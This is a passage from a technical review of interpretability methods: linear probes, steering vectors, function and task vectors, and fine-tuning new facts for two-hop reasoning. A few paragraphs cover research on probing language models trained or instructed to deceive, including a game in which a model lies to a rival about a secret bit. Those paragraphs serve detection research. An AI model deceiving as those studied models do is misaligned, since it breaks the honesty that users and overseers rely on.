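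In the second case, the experimenters first probed for the wrong labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello and tested whether it tracked the board. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, while small nonlinear networks did well, so the model seemed not to encode the board as simple directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent). Linear probes then worked almost perfectly, and adding the new directions changed which moves the model treated as legal.

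With the old labels, a difference of means would have been zero if the examples came equally from Black's and White's turns. Let m be the average activation when a square holds a disc of the player to move, and y the average when it holds the opponent's. A black disc gives m on Black's turns and y on White's, so the average for black is (m + y)/2. The average for white is (y + m)/2, which is the same. Examples collected only on Black's turns would give m − y, a usable vector, but adding it on one of White's turns would stand for a white disc, the opposite of its label.

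### Features a probe uses and features the model uses

A direction can also align only partly with the features that influence the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's vector aligned with the probe direction, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

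They then removed groups of features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they removed at layer 20 | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The amount removed doesn't explain the difference between the sets, since the 16 most aligned features made up 13.9% of the stream's length and the shared ones only 5.7%. So the network does use the probe direction, but much of the direction's effect runs through features other than those most aligned with it. When an experimenter inserts the whole vector, part of its length probably lies along features with little influence on the answer.

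However, "features the model uses" overstates what the second ranking shows. Removing the 16 features that scored highest on that ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, no more than removing the probe's top features. In a separate count, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the features shared by both rankings might reflect a general bias towards answering "True" rather than a judgment about the statement. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and it removes features, whereas an insertion would add them.

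### The case for a badly estimated vector

The rival explanation for many of these failures is that the model had downstream components that could read the concept, but the experimenters inserted a poor vector for it. The best evidence for this comes from Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), who studied 512 concepts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. The concepts were fears, moods, places a person loves, personas and fields of expertise. For each concept, they took 400 general statements and began half of them with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they then computed a vector separating prompts with the instruction from prompts without it.

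How well the vectors steered the model depended on the token at which the activations were recorded. Every prompt ended with the same four chat-format tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the opening marker steered 74.5% of the fears, while vectors from the other three tokens steered 9% to 12%. For moods, the closing marker worked better than the opening one, at 99.0% against 72.5%. Earlier work had used the closing marker throughout, which would have made about nine in ten fears seem unsteerable.

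Davarmanesh and colleagues automated the choice of token by picking the one at each layer that attended most to the instruction, which raised the overall success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%. They also changed the label for each prompt containing the instruction from 1 to the chosen token's attention to the instruction, because an instruction about fear may matter a lot for one statement and hardly at all for another. With both changes, about 95% of the concepts could be steered. The model's weights had not changed, so the model must have been able to read those extra concepts from the start.

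This settles the question for these 512 concepts, but it doesn't apply to every failure. The method starts from a plain-language instruction that already makes the model express the concept, which practically guarantees that some later component reads it. There was no such guarantee for the relation "parallel" in Liang and colleagues' sketches. Success here also means that the text expresses the concept, so the figures don't show whether the model could use it in further reasoning.

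A probe can be badly estimated even when its accuracy is perfect. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the truth and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish between them. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many examples, so better labels alone don't explain the size of the improvement. Jayabahu didn't insert anything, but someone who used the first probe's weights as a "truth" vector might be inserting "the required answer" instead, and they couldn't discover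 the mistake by testing on ally trials.

Many different directions can give a probe near-perfect accuracy, and the probe's settings also affect which one it finds. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probes trained with no penalty and with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 most heavily weighted features.

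Braun's work on Llama 2-7B-Chat is evidence that poor estimation is not the whole problem. He computed steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt and found that, for the same behaviour, they pointed in noticeably different directions. Yet they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If poor estimation were the only cause, we would expect some of the vectors to work where others failed. The pattern fits his conclusion that a single direction is sometimes the wrong kind of edit. Liu's results hint at the same thing. Fixed vectors gained nothing, but a small trained network that computed a different edit for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers while making 104 correct ones wrong.

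No list of failed vectors can refute the bad-vector explanation, because someone can always propose an untried vector.

### Telling the causes apart

One way around this is to swap in an activation recorded from a prompt in which the concept is present, instead of estimating a vector. If the swap changes the model's behaviour and the vector doesn't, a reader exists and the vector is at fault. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they damaged the input for one element of a sketch and then restored its clean activation. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back 75% to 84% of the probe's original predictions. Since these weren't the model's answers, the result doesn't show whether any of the model's own readers used the activation.

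An even easier check is to state the concept plainly in the prompt, or to give the model an input that clearly has the property, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, inserting a direction for the concept is unlikely to change it either. The causes below can occur together, and most of the studies above varied only one or two of the conditions in the right-hand column.

| Cause of failure | Observation that points to it |
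|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Another vector for the same concept works at the same layer, positions and length |
| Wrong layer | The same recipe works when the experimenter computes and adds the vector at a different layer |
| Wrong position | The same vector works at other token positions, or at all of them together |
| Too weak | The intended effect appears at a greater length, at which random vectors still do little |
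| Too strong | The intended effect appears at a smaller length, and at the original length random vectors do similar damage |
| Wrong shape | Swapping in recorded activations works prompt by prompt, but no single vector works across prompts |
| No reader | The model doesn't act on the concept even when the prompt supplies it, swaps fail at every layer and position, and only training changes the behaviour |

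The last row always refers to a particular use of the concept. For example, a model may use the relation between two lines to predict the next coordinate even if it has no path from that relation to the word "parallel".

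## Inserting a task: function vectors and the layers where they work

The effects of inserting a vector at the wrong layer or position are easiest to study with tasks, because a language model can learn a simple task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After ten pairs such as "good" and "bad", the model answers a new word with its opposite, although the prompt doesn't contain an instruction to do so. Information about the task has to move from the examples to the position where the model answers, so an experimenter can copy a vector from that position into a prompt without examples and repeat the test at every layer. Tasks are also a good test of whether a model uses the vector or only outputs a particular word because of it, since the right answer changes with each question.

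### From example prompts to a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token of the prompt. They searched only the heads because no other part of the model moves information between positions. Most of their detailed results come from GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads each.

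1. For each task, they ran 100 prompts through the model, each with ten correct pairs followed by a new word. They recorded every head's output at the last token and averaged it over the prompts. The new word differs between prompts, so most information about it should average out, leaving what the prompts have in common.
2. They wrote 25 corrupted prompts per task by shuffling the answers, so that "good" might come with "slow". The format and the words stay the same, but the relation between question and answer disappears.
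3. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average ā from the first step, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer:

   effect = P(right answer | corrupted prompt, head output set to ā) − P(right answer | corrupted prompt).

They did this for all 448 heads and averaged each head's effect over 18 tasks. They then took the ten heads with the largest average effects and, for each task, summed those heads' average outputs to get the task's function vector, v = ā₁ + … + ā₁₀.

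Each ā includes the multiplication by W_O, so v has the same dimensions as the residual stream. To insert the task, the experimenter adds v to the stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples. The ten heads are the same for every task, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. No head has a large effect alone, and the best one raised the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points.

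Shuffled prompts are a stricter control than prompts with no examples, because they still show what kind of word the answer should be. Across six tasks, GPT-J correctly answered 39.1% of shuffled prompts but only 5.5% of prompts without examples. A head that conveyed only "the answer is a capital city" should therefore have gained little in the third step.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson published a related method in the same year, which *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends. The experimenter records the whole hidden state at the last token of a prompt with examples, then uses it to overwrite the state at the same layer and position in a prompt without them. Hendel and colleagues call the recorded state a task vector, a term that elsewhere often means the difference between two models' weights. The swap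 doesn't require choosing heads or a strength, but it deletes whatever the earlier layers had computed at that position. This includes any information about the new word that had already reached the last token, so later heads have to fetch it again.

### Antonyms in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues tested antonyms only on words that GPT-J gets right when the prompt includes ten examples, so a score of 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the examples. They first averaged the whole hidden state at layer 12 over many antonym prompts and added it to prompts with no examples, which produced the right antonym for 24.3% of words. Adding the function vector at layer 9 instead raised this to 48.2%. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", the antonym appeared within five tokens 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector.

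A fixed shift between word embeddings couldn't produce this result. If adding v to the embedding of "big" gave "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big" again, so 2v would be zero. Later layers must combine the vector with the word in a more complicated way.

The vector for capital cities gives more direct evidence. Under the logit lens, its top words are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". But adding it to a prompt about South Africa raised the log-probability of the first piece of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. With Syria, "Damascus" rose by 4.9. The model uses the vector in the sense defined earlier, because further computation combines it with the country.

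Todd and colleagues also trained substitute vectors to match the original vectors' logit lens outputs. A substitute that matched the antonym vector's top 100 words reached only 4.8% accuracy. For capitals, the same procedure reached 58.1%, against 83.2% for the real vector, so part of that vector's effect may be a general preference for capital cities. Matching all 50,000 words raised accuracy to 39.6% for antonyms but lowered it to 29.0% for capitals. These results are hard to explain, because there are far more words than dimensions, so a full match should almost fix the vector's direction. The results for capitals varied a lot between runs, which may partly explain this.

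### Accuracy by insertion layer

When the researchers added the same vector at each layer in turn, accuracy was high in the early and middle layers and then fell sharply, to nearly zero in the last layers.

| Model | Layers | Usual insertion layer | Where accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 | About two thirds of the way through, near layer 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 | Around layers 20 to 25 |
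| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | After layer 48 |

An inserted representation's reading window is the range of layers in which the model can still use it. Inserted facts have a reading window too. For these tasks, the window seems to end between half and two thirds of the way through the network, and the model's ability to use the representation drops most sharply in the largest models.

Not every task follows this curve. Todd and colleagues distinguish tasks where the model must produce a word that isn't in the prompt, such as antonyms, from tasks where it picks a word from the prompt, such as finding the fruit in a list. In GPT-J, accuracy on the picking tasks hardly depended on the layer. In Llama 2 70B, however, many of these tasks also showed the sharp drop around layer 48. For synonyms, sentiment and a few other tasks, the vector had little effect on GPT-J at any layer.

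### Why late insertions fail

The argument about readers implies that the components that carry out the task are in the middle layers. A vector added after them reaches just a few late components and the output matrix, which can only turn it into a general preference for words like "Moscow" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues argue along these lines. If the vector worked by directly raising the scores of the right words, adding it late should work as well as adding it early, because the stream would carry it to the output matrix either way. Their evidence for the middle-layer components is indirect, however, because they infer them from the curve and don't identify the heads or MLP units that respond to the vector.

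At least three other explanations could produce the same drop.

The first is length. In many models the stream vector gets longer with depth, so a function vector of constant length becomes a smaller part of it. Todd and colleagues added the vector at its original length everywhere. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) multiplied function vectors by factors from 0.5 to 64 at every layer and found that many models needed a factor other than 1. But they summarize results for the best combination of settings for each model and task, so we can't tell from these summaries whether a longer vector would remove the late drop.

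Alternatively, the vector may be in the wrong form for late layers, because it sums outputs from heads at different depths and adds the sum at a single layer. Todd and colleagues tested something close to this by adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. On prompts without examples, the results matched the function vector's best accuracy for most of the six tasks, though French translation was worse and past tenses were better. Mixing outputs from different depths therefore seems to do little harm. However, one of the ten heads is at layer 24, well past the drop. Restoring its output helped on corrupted prompts, so something after layer 24 must respond to it, possibly only the output matrix.

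In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) suggest a third explanation, that a late addition can't correct what earlier layers have already computed, whereas a swap can overwrite it. Without examples, GPT-J tends to repeat the question, answering "Sunday" with "Sunday", so a vector added late would have to outweigh an answer that is already forming. In their experiments on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, task vectors did tend to work at later layers than function vectors. By the swap test described earlier, if a swap succeeds at a layer where an addition fails, missing readers can't explain the failure.

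However, the clearest example in the paper doesn't establish this. The task was to pick out the negation word in a sentence, and both methods reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, function vectors in the middle layers and task vectors in the late ones. But the sentences contained only three negation words, "not", "no" and "n't". A state copied from a late layer may already contain the answer "not" from its original prompt, and that answer would often be right for the new sentence too. This shortcut fails for antonyms, because two different words almost never have the same antonym.

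Measuring the scores of particular answers for each insertion layer would help separate these explanations. If a late insertion still raises "Pretoria" much more than "London" when the question is about South Africa, the readers are still present and the vector is too weak or too late to change the top answer. If it raises all capitals by similar amounts, only the direct route is left. Todd and colleagues measured changes of this kind, but not layer by layer.

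I think the reader explanation is broadly right, because a fixed vector can't give a different correct answer for each word unless some later computation combines the vector with the word. But the drop in accuracy shows only where adding this vector stops working, and there may be readers in later layers too.

### How much the results vary between models

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer, and for function vectors they also varied the strength and the number of heads. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the best setting recovered more than a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples. "Default" means the original strength and one of two fixed numbers of heads.

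| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because each is the best score from many settings tested on the same 50 words. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the full search covers 2,048 settings. With 50 words, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some settings will score well by luck. This makes the failures more convincing, since about a quarter of the combinations never exceeded half of the five-example accuracy even with this advantage.

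The researchers conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions. They have strong evidence against the assumption that a few heads carry the task. On the capital cities task, two heads were nearly enough in GPT-J. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the model's heads. Translation out of English also needed more heads than translation into it. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and the researchers found no feature of the architecture that explained the differences.

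The results give less evidence about whether readers are missing. The full search raised the percentage of combinations above the 90% mark from 20% to 52% without changing any model's weights, so many of the failures at default settings were due to the settings. A model that can do a task when its prompt contains examples also has components that carry out the task. In the remaining cases, inserting one vector at one layer and position failed to activate those components.

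Gemma 3 is a clear case of this. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work on any of the three sizes they tried, but swapping in task vectors restored accuracy on most of the simple tasks, so the same models had later components that could use an inserted task. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the model's normalization and the growing length of its residual stream vectors make function vectors too weak at later layers. Function vectors also gave mixed results in the older Gemma 2 family, and were especially poor in its 27-billion-parameter model.

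### Which token to use

Both methods normally use the last token before the answer, which in these prompts is the colon after "A". To test other tokens, Li and colleagues recorded states at the earlier "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A", then copied each state to the matching token in a prompt without examples. For most of the 14 simple tasks, these states restored little or no accuracy. States from the final colon worked well, and worked better when the original prompt contained more examples.

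Still, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly at each of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks explain some of this accuracy, but it stayed high on nine list tasks that use the same words. Probe accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose the final colon over the other positions, even though it was the only one that reliably worked.

A failed swap at an early token might mean that the recorded state doesn't contain the task in a usable form, or that later layers can't use the task from that position. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by copying states between different tokens. States from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when inserted at the final colon, so they did contain something useful. In the Qwen3 models, states from the final colon also had some effect when inserted at other positions. The positions therefore differ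 less sharply than the first experiment suggests.

Longer answers need more than one insertion. One of their tasks asks for an antonym, a capital and a French translation in a single answer, separated by commas. Inserting a state from the final colon made the model produce the first part but not the rest. The researchers then inserted states at the commas within the answer. With states recorded at the matching commas in example prompts, Gemma 3 produced the next part correctly 30% to 46% of the time and Qwen3 20% to 29%. With states from the colon, both did so less than 1% of the time. Each insertion helped with only the next part, and anything after that was almost always wrong.

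Repeating the same vector at every token may therefore not be enough. Yanaka and Yamamoto did this with function vectors for a task that takes several tokens, marking the words that a negation applies to. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, even though they tested only sentences that the models marked correctly when given ten examples. They note that the models may also have had trouble understanding the task.

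For some tasks, no single state seems to be enough, even when the answer is short. Gemma 3 got better at counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words when it was given more examples, but the task vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which may be spread over several tokens or layers.

### Choosing a layer and position

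These results suggest a procedure for inserting a task into a new model.

1. Check that the model can do the task with examples. Divide the question and answer pairs into three sets, for making the vector, choosing the settings and measuring the final accuracy.
2. Swap whole states at the last token before the answer, at every layer or every third layer. Take each state from a prompt with a different question, so that it can't bring the right answer with it.
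3. Add the function vector at the layers where swaps worked and at some earlier ones, with several strengths and numbers of heads. Set the strength relative to the length of the stream at that layer, and compare each result with a random vector of the same length.
4. If the answer has several parts, record a separate vector at each boundary between them and insert it at the matching boundary.
5. Fix all the settings, then measure accuracy once on the third set.

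Li and colleagues chose their layers in a similar way, using 50 questions per task and testing on the rest, which was more than 400 for most tasks. With 50 questions, neighbouring layers' scores will often be too close to show which layer is better, so a layer in the middle of the good range is safer than the highest-scoring one. Todd and colleagues usually chose a layer a third of the way through the network, which is a reasonable place to start.

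If accuracy stays close to its level without insertion at every layer, this vector doesn't start the task from any layer at this position and strength. If the model can still do the task from examples in the prompt, this result isn't evidence that it lacks downstream components that can read the task. Swapping in the whole state can then show whether the problem is the vector. If that also fails at every layer, the task may depend on several positions at once, as counting seems to.

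If the curve stays flat and high, the model may have readers for the task right up to the last layers, or the vector may be working through the output matrix alone. For example, if the task is to pick the fruit from "plum, horse, otter", a model given no examples may already give all three words high scores because they are in the prompt. A vector that slightly raises the score of every fruit would then put "plum" on top, whichever layer it entered at. This might explain the flat curves for GPT-J, though Todd and colleagues don't test it. Picking the last word of a list is a better check, because a fixed preference for certain words can't identify a position in the list.

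## Inserting a fact or entity: why a model can state it and fail to use it

Facts are a sharper test of insertion than tasks, because a model can repeat a fact without being able to use it. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, continuing its training on a few sentences that falsely stated that gelato comes from Portugal. Models trained this way stated their new facts 97% to 100% of the time. Yet the gelato model completed "The capital of the country where gelato originated is" with "Rome" rather than "Lisbon".

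To answer that question, the model has to reach Portugal internally and then look up its capital, all before it writes anything, so repeating "Portugal" isn't enough. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the intermediate answer, here Portugal, the bridge entity. A model that answers "Lisbon" has probably used the new fact rather than just repeated it.

A right answer can also come from a shortcut. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The paper excludes a question if the model gives the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model then didn't need the whole question. The model must also answer immediately, because if it could write "John Lennon" first, the bridge would become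 ordinary input and the test would no longer show whether the internal representation was usable.

### New facts that do not combine

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also contained the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could often combine them by writing out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy on the 243 held-out questions stayed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same on the right answers as on answers shuffled between questions.

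The models combined two facts with above-zero accuracy when both appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only the first was new. In the last case, for example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. Across 17 such datasets, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly, though it knew about 65% of the second facts.

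Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Learning whom Russ married trains the network to produce "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to look up a city when given "Hay". Neither task requires the network to represent Hay the same way in both roles.

They also tried two remedies. The first was to train the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, because a transformer runs through its layers once and can't use a bridge that it finds in layer 20 to look up a fact stored in layer 10. Accuracy stayed at chance. The second was an extra loss that pushed the state at layer 10 towards the bridge, either by raising the bridge's score under the logit lens or by making the state resemble the bridge's input embedding. This didn't help either, but the result is hard to interpret because the models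 never formed the intended state on new questions. The extra loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones.

Small models trained from scratch show another way that combining facts can fail. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 made-up facts and built two-step training questions from 95% of them. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from that 95%, even when the first fact didn't. If the second fact came from the remaining 5%, they failed no matter how long training continued.

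Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the upper layers. When a model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers already produce a representation of the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into a word and never have to look up that fact from a bridge. A single matrix could predict the last layer's state from layer 5's almost perfectly for one-step questions, but much less well for two-step ones. Training the upper layers further on the neglected facts, with hidden states as inputs in place of tokens, substantially improved performance on the failing questions, although this training included no two-step questions. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, got small models to combine facts by also training them to map each bridge token to itself, which ties its input and output roles together.

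So a two-step question can fail because the bridge is in the wrong form, or because the later layers lack a reader, meaning they can't look up the second fact from any bridge. When both facts are new, as with Russ and Hay, either problem could be the cause. A missing reader is less likely when the model learned the second fact in pretraining, particularly if it can already combine that fact with others.

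### First steps that finish too late

Pretrained models also fail to combine facts they know separately. Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to look for the layers where each step happens. They copied the hidden state from the end of "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents, then checked whether it wrote about John Lennon, the bridge entity. The bridge appeared in 41% to 78% of cases across six models, mostly from early layers. The final answer tended to appear later, at the last token of the question.

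They suspected that some questions fail because the bridge appears after the layers that could use it. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The gap was smaller in the other five models, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Back-patching tests this idea more directly. The experimenter records the state at some position in a late layer, runs the same prompt again, and puts the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same position. The layers in between then process it a second time. Back-patching produced the right answer to 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts, depending on the model and the position.

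These percentages are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of source and target layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Their main results don't include a control with the same number of replacements using unrelated states, so some repairs may be due to chance. They also say that back-patching isn't a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

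The repair may not work through the bridge, either. In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes could already decode the right answer from the last token. Copying a late state from that token to an earlier layer might therefore strengthen an answer that was already forming.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interpret back-patching in roughly this way in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found that the final answer sometimes appears at an earlier layer than the bridges leading to it. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average (at the last token), and the first bridge at layer 5.6 (at the subject's last token). They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. On this account,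 back-patching helps by making the answer easier to recall in early layers.

The evidence against a sequence of steps is weaker for two-step questions. On average, the bridge appeared before the answer in both models, at layer 4.6 versus 10.1 in Llama 3. But the order was reversed in 37% of the two-step questions where both could be decoded, and in 70% for four steps. GPT-J's averages showed no reversal between the first bridge and the final answer for any number of steps. Liu and colleagues also note that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and can contain common countries or cities by chance. The reversal in Llama 3 remained after they filtered the output to reduce this noise.

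A back-patched state comes from the same question and may already contain the answer, so a cleaner test is to insert a bridge entity recorded from an unrelated sentence.

### The reading window for an entity

Shi ran this experiment on three models. Each prompt asked a question about a country, but identified the country with a description such as "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the description's last token, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state that the same model computes for the country's name in the sentence "This is about [country]." The replacement involved no training.

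| Model | Accuracy without injection | Best accuracy with injection | Accuracy with the entity named in the question | Layers where injection works | Layer where reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 6–12 | 26 |

Injection recovered about 60% to 90% of the accuracy that the model reached when the question named the entity, but it failed at late layers. An injected entity therefore seems to be usable only within a limited range of layers, as tasks are in the function vector experiments, and this range ends early for a single replacement.

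The last column comes from a different measurement. Shi took questions that the unedited models answered correctly and blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge position from a chosen layer onwards. Reading counts as finished at the earliest starting layer for which at least 90% of the answers stay correct. In Qwen2.5-7B that is layer 24 of 28, well after the last layer where injection works. The two results are compatible if components throughout the window read the bridge. A replacement at layer 20 would then reach only the last few of these components, after the earlier ones have responded to the old state.

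Cutting off the bridge from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers, so the model could still give more than half of them without later tokens attending to that position at all. It may have taken a route that the reading window doesn't describe, such as using other tokens in the description or, as Liu and colleagues propose, recalling the answer more directly.

### The bridge after fine-tuning

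Shi then fine-tuned the models on false facts from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions for testing edits to a model's knowledge. The important test has 213 questions in which the new fact supplies the bridge and the model already knows the second fact. After plain fine-tuning, each model answered 30% of them correctly.

To see what had happened to the bridge, Shi measured the relative squared distance

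‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the state at the bridge position in the test question and e is the unedited model's state for the new entity. The ratio is 0 when the states are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular and equally long. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning, so the bridge was no closer to the new entity than before. It was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

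Two kinds of wrong answer fit these measurements. The first, "Rome", is what one would expect if the later layers still read the bridge as Italy. In the second, the model answers with the bridge itself. For example, after learning that the band the Fireballs came from England, it named "England" as their country's head of state. The second kind made up 25% to 56% of the failures for plain fine-tuning and for CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

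Replacing the bridge state alone corrected many of the answers. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the 213 questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.21–0.28, depending on the training method, to 0.54–0.55. Accuracy in the other two models also rose, to 0.35–0.51. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20, so the improvement depends on which entity is inserted. By the swap test used earlier for failed steering vectors, downstream readers for the entity exist, but fine-tuning had given them the wrong state to read.

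Shi's conclusion that the second step is intact is slightly too strong. The same replacement gave 0.68 in the unedited Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in the unedited Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 after fine-tuning. Some of the loss must come from something other than the bridge state, perhaps damage that the training did elsewhere.

### The LEGIBLE loss

These results led Shi to the read–write contract, the rule that a write must produce the representation that downstream computation reads. At the bridge position, a model that has learned the new fact should be in the same state as if it had just read the new entity's name, and it should stay close to that state until the second step has finished reading. The training method LEGIBLE turns this rule into a loss with three terms.

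The usual language-modelling loss, L_LM, trains the model to predict the next word in the new sentence and six paraphrases. This teaches the model to produce "Portugal" after "Gelato was created in the country of". The loss doesn't directly constrain the model's state at the end of "gelato's country of origin", because the right answer to the training sentence doesn't depend on that phrase.

The next term supplies the missing constraint. Let s be the subject (gelato), o the new object (Portugal) and d(s) a description that refers to the object through the subject. Let h_t(d(s)) be the state of the model in training at the description's last token and layer t. The target e_t(o) is the unedited model's state at the last token of "This is about Portugal", at the same layer. The loss is the distance from the previous experiment,

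L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²,

averaged over several descriptions. Dividing by the target's squared length keeps the term on a similar scale across layers and models whose states differ in length.

A network could reduce L_read cheaply by moving every phrase about a country of origin towards Portugal, including those about pizza and sushi. The third term discourages this. For a few other subjects s′ of the same relation, it penalizes any departure from the unedited model's state h⁰:

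L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖².

The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), with w = 3.

The L_keep term helped both models keep their correct answers about other subjects of the relation. In an early version with hand-written descriptions, it raised the share of these answers kept from 32% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8% to 30% for Llama-3-8B.

Shi sets the target layer t to the layer where reading ends, although a one-time injection works only much earlier. Training also changes the weights of the lower layers, so a target at layer 24 moves the bridge towards the new entity from about layer 8 onwards. With the target at layer 10, the state drifted away again, to a distance of 0.56 by layer 24, and accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59. Adding a vector to a frozen model doesn't change the lower layers, so the vector has to be added early.

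### How well it works

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions. The first row is the unedited model's accuracy on the original versions, where both facts come from its own knowledge. The logit-lens row shows results with Balesni and colleagues' extra loss. AlphaEdit writes the fact into early MLP layers at the subject's name, and its objective has no term for the bridge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
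|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logit-lens loss | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

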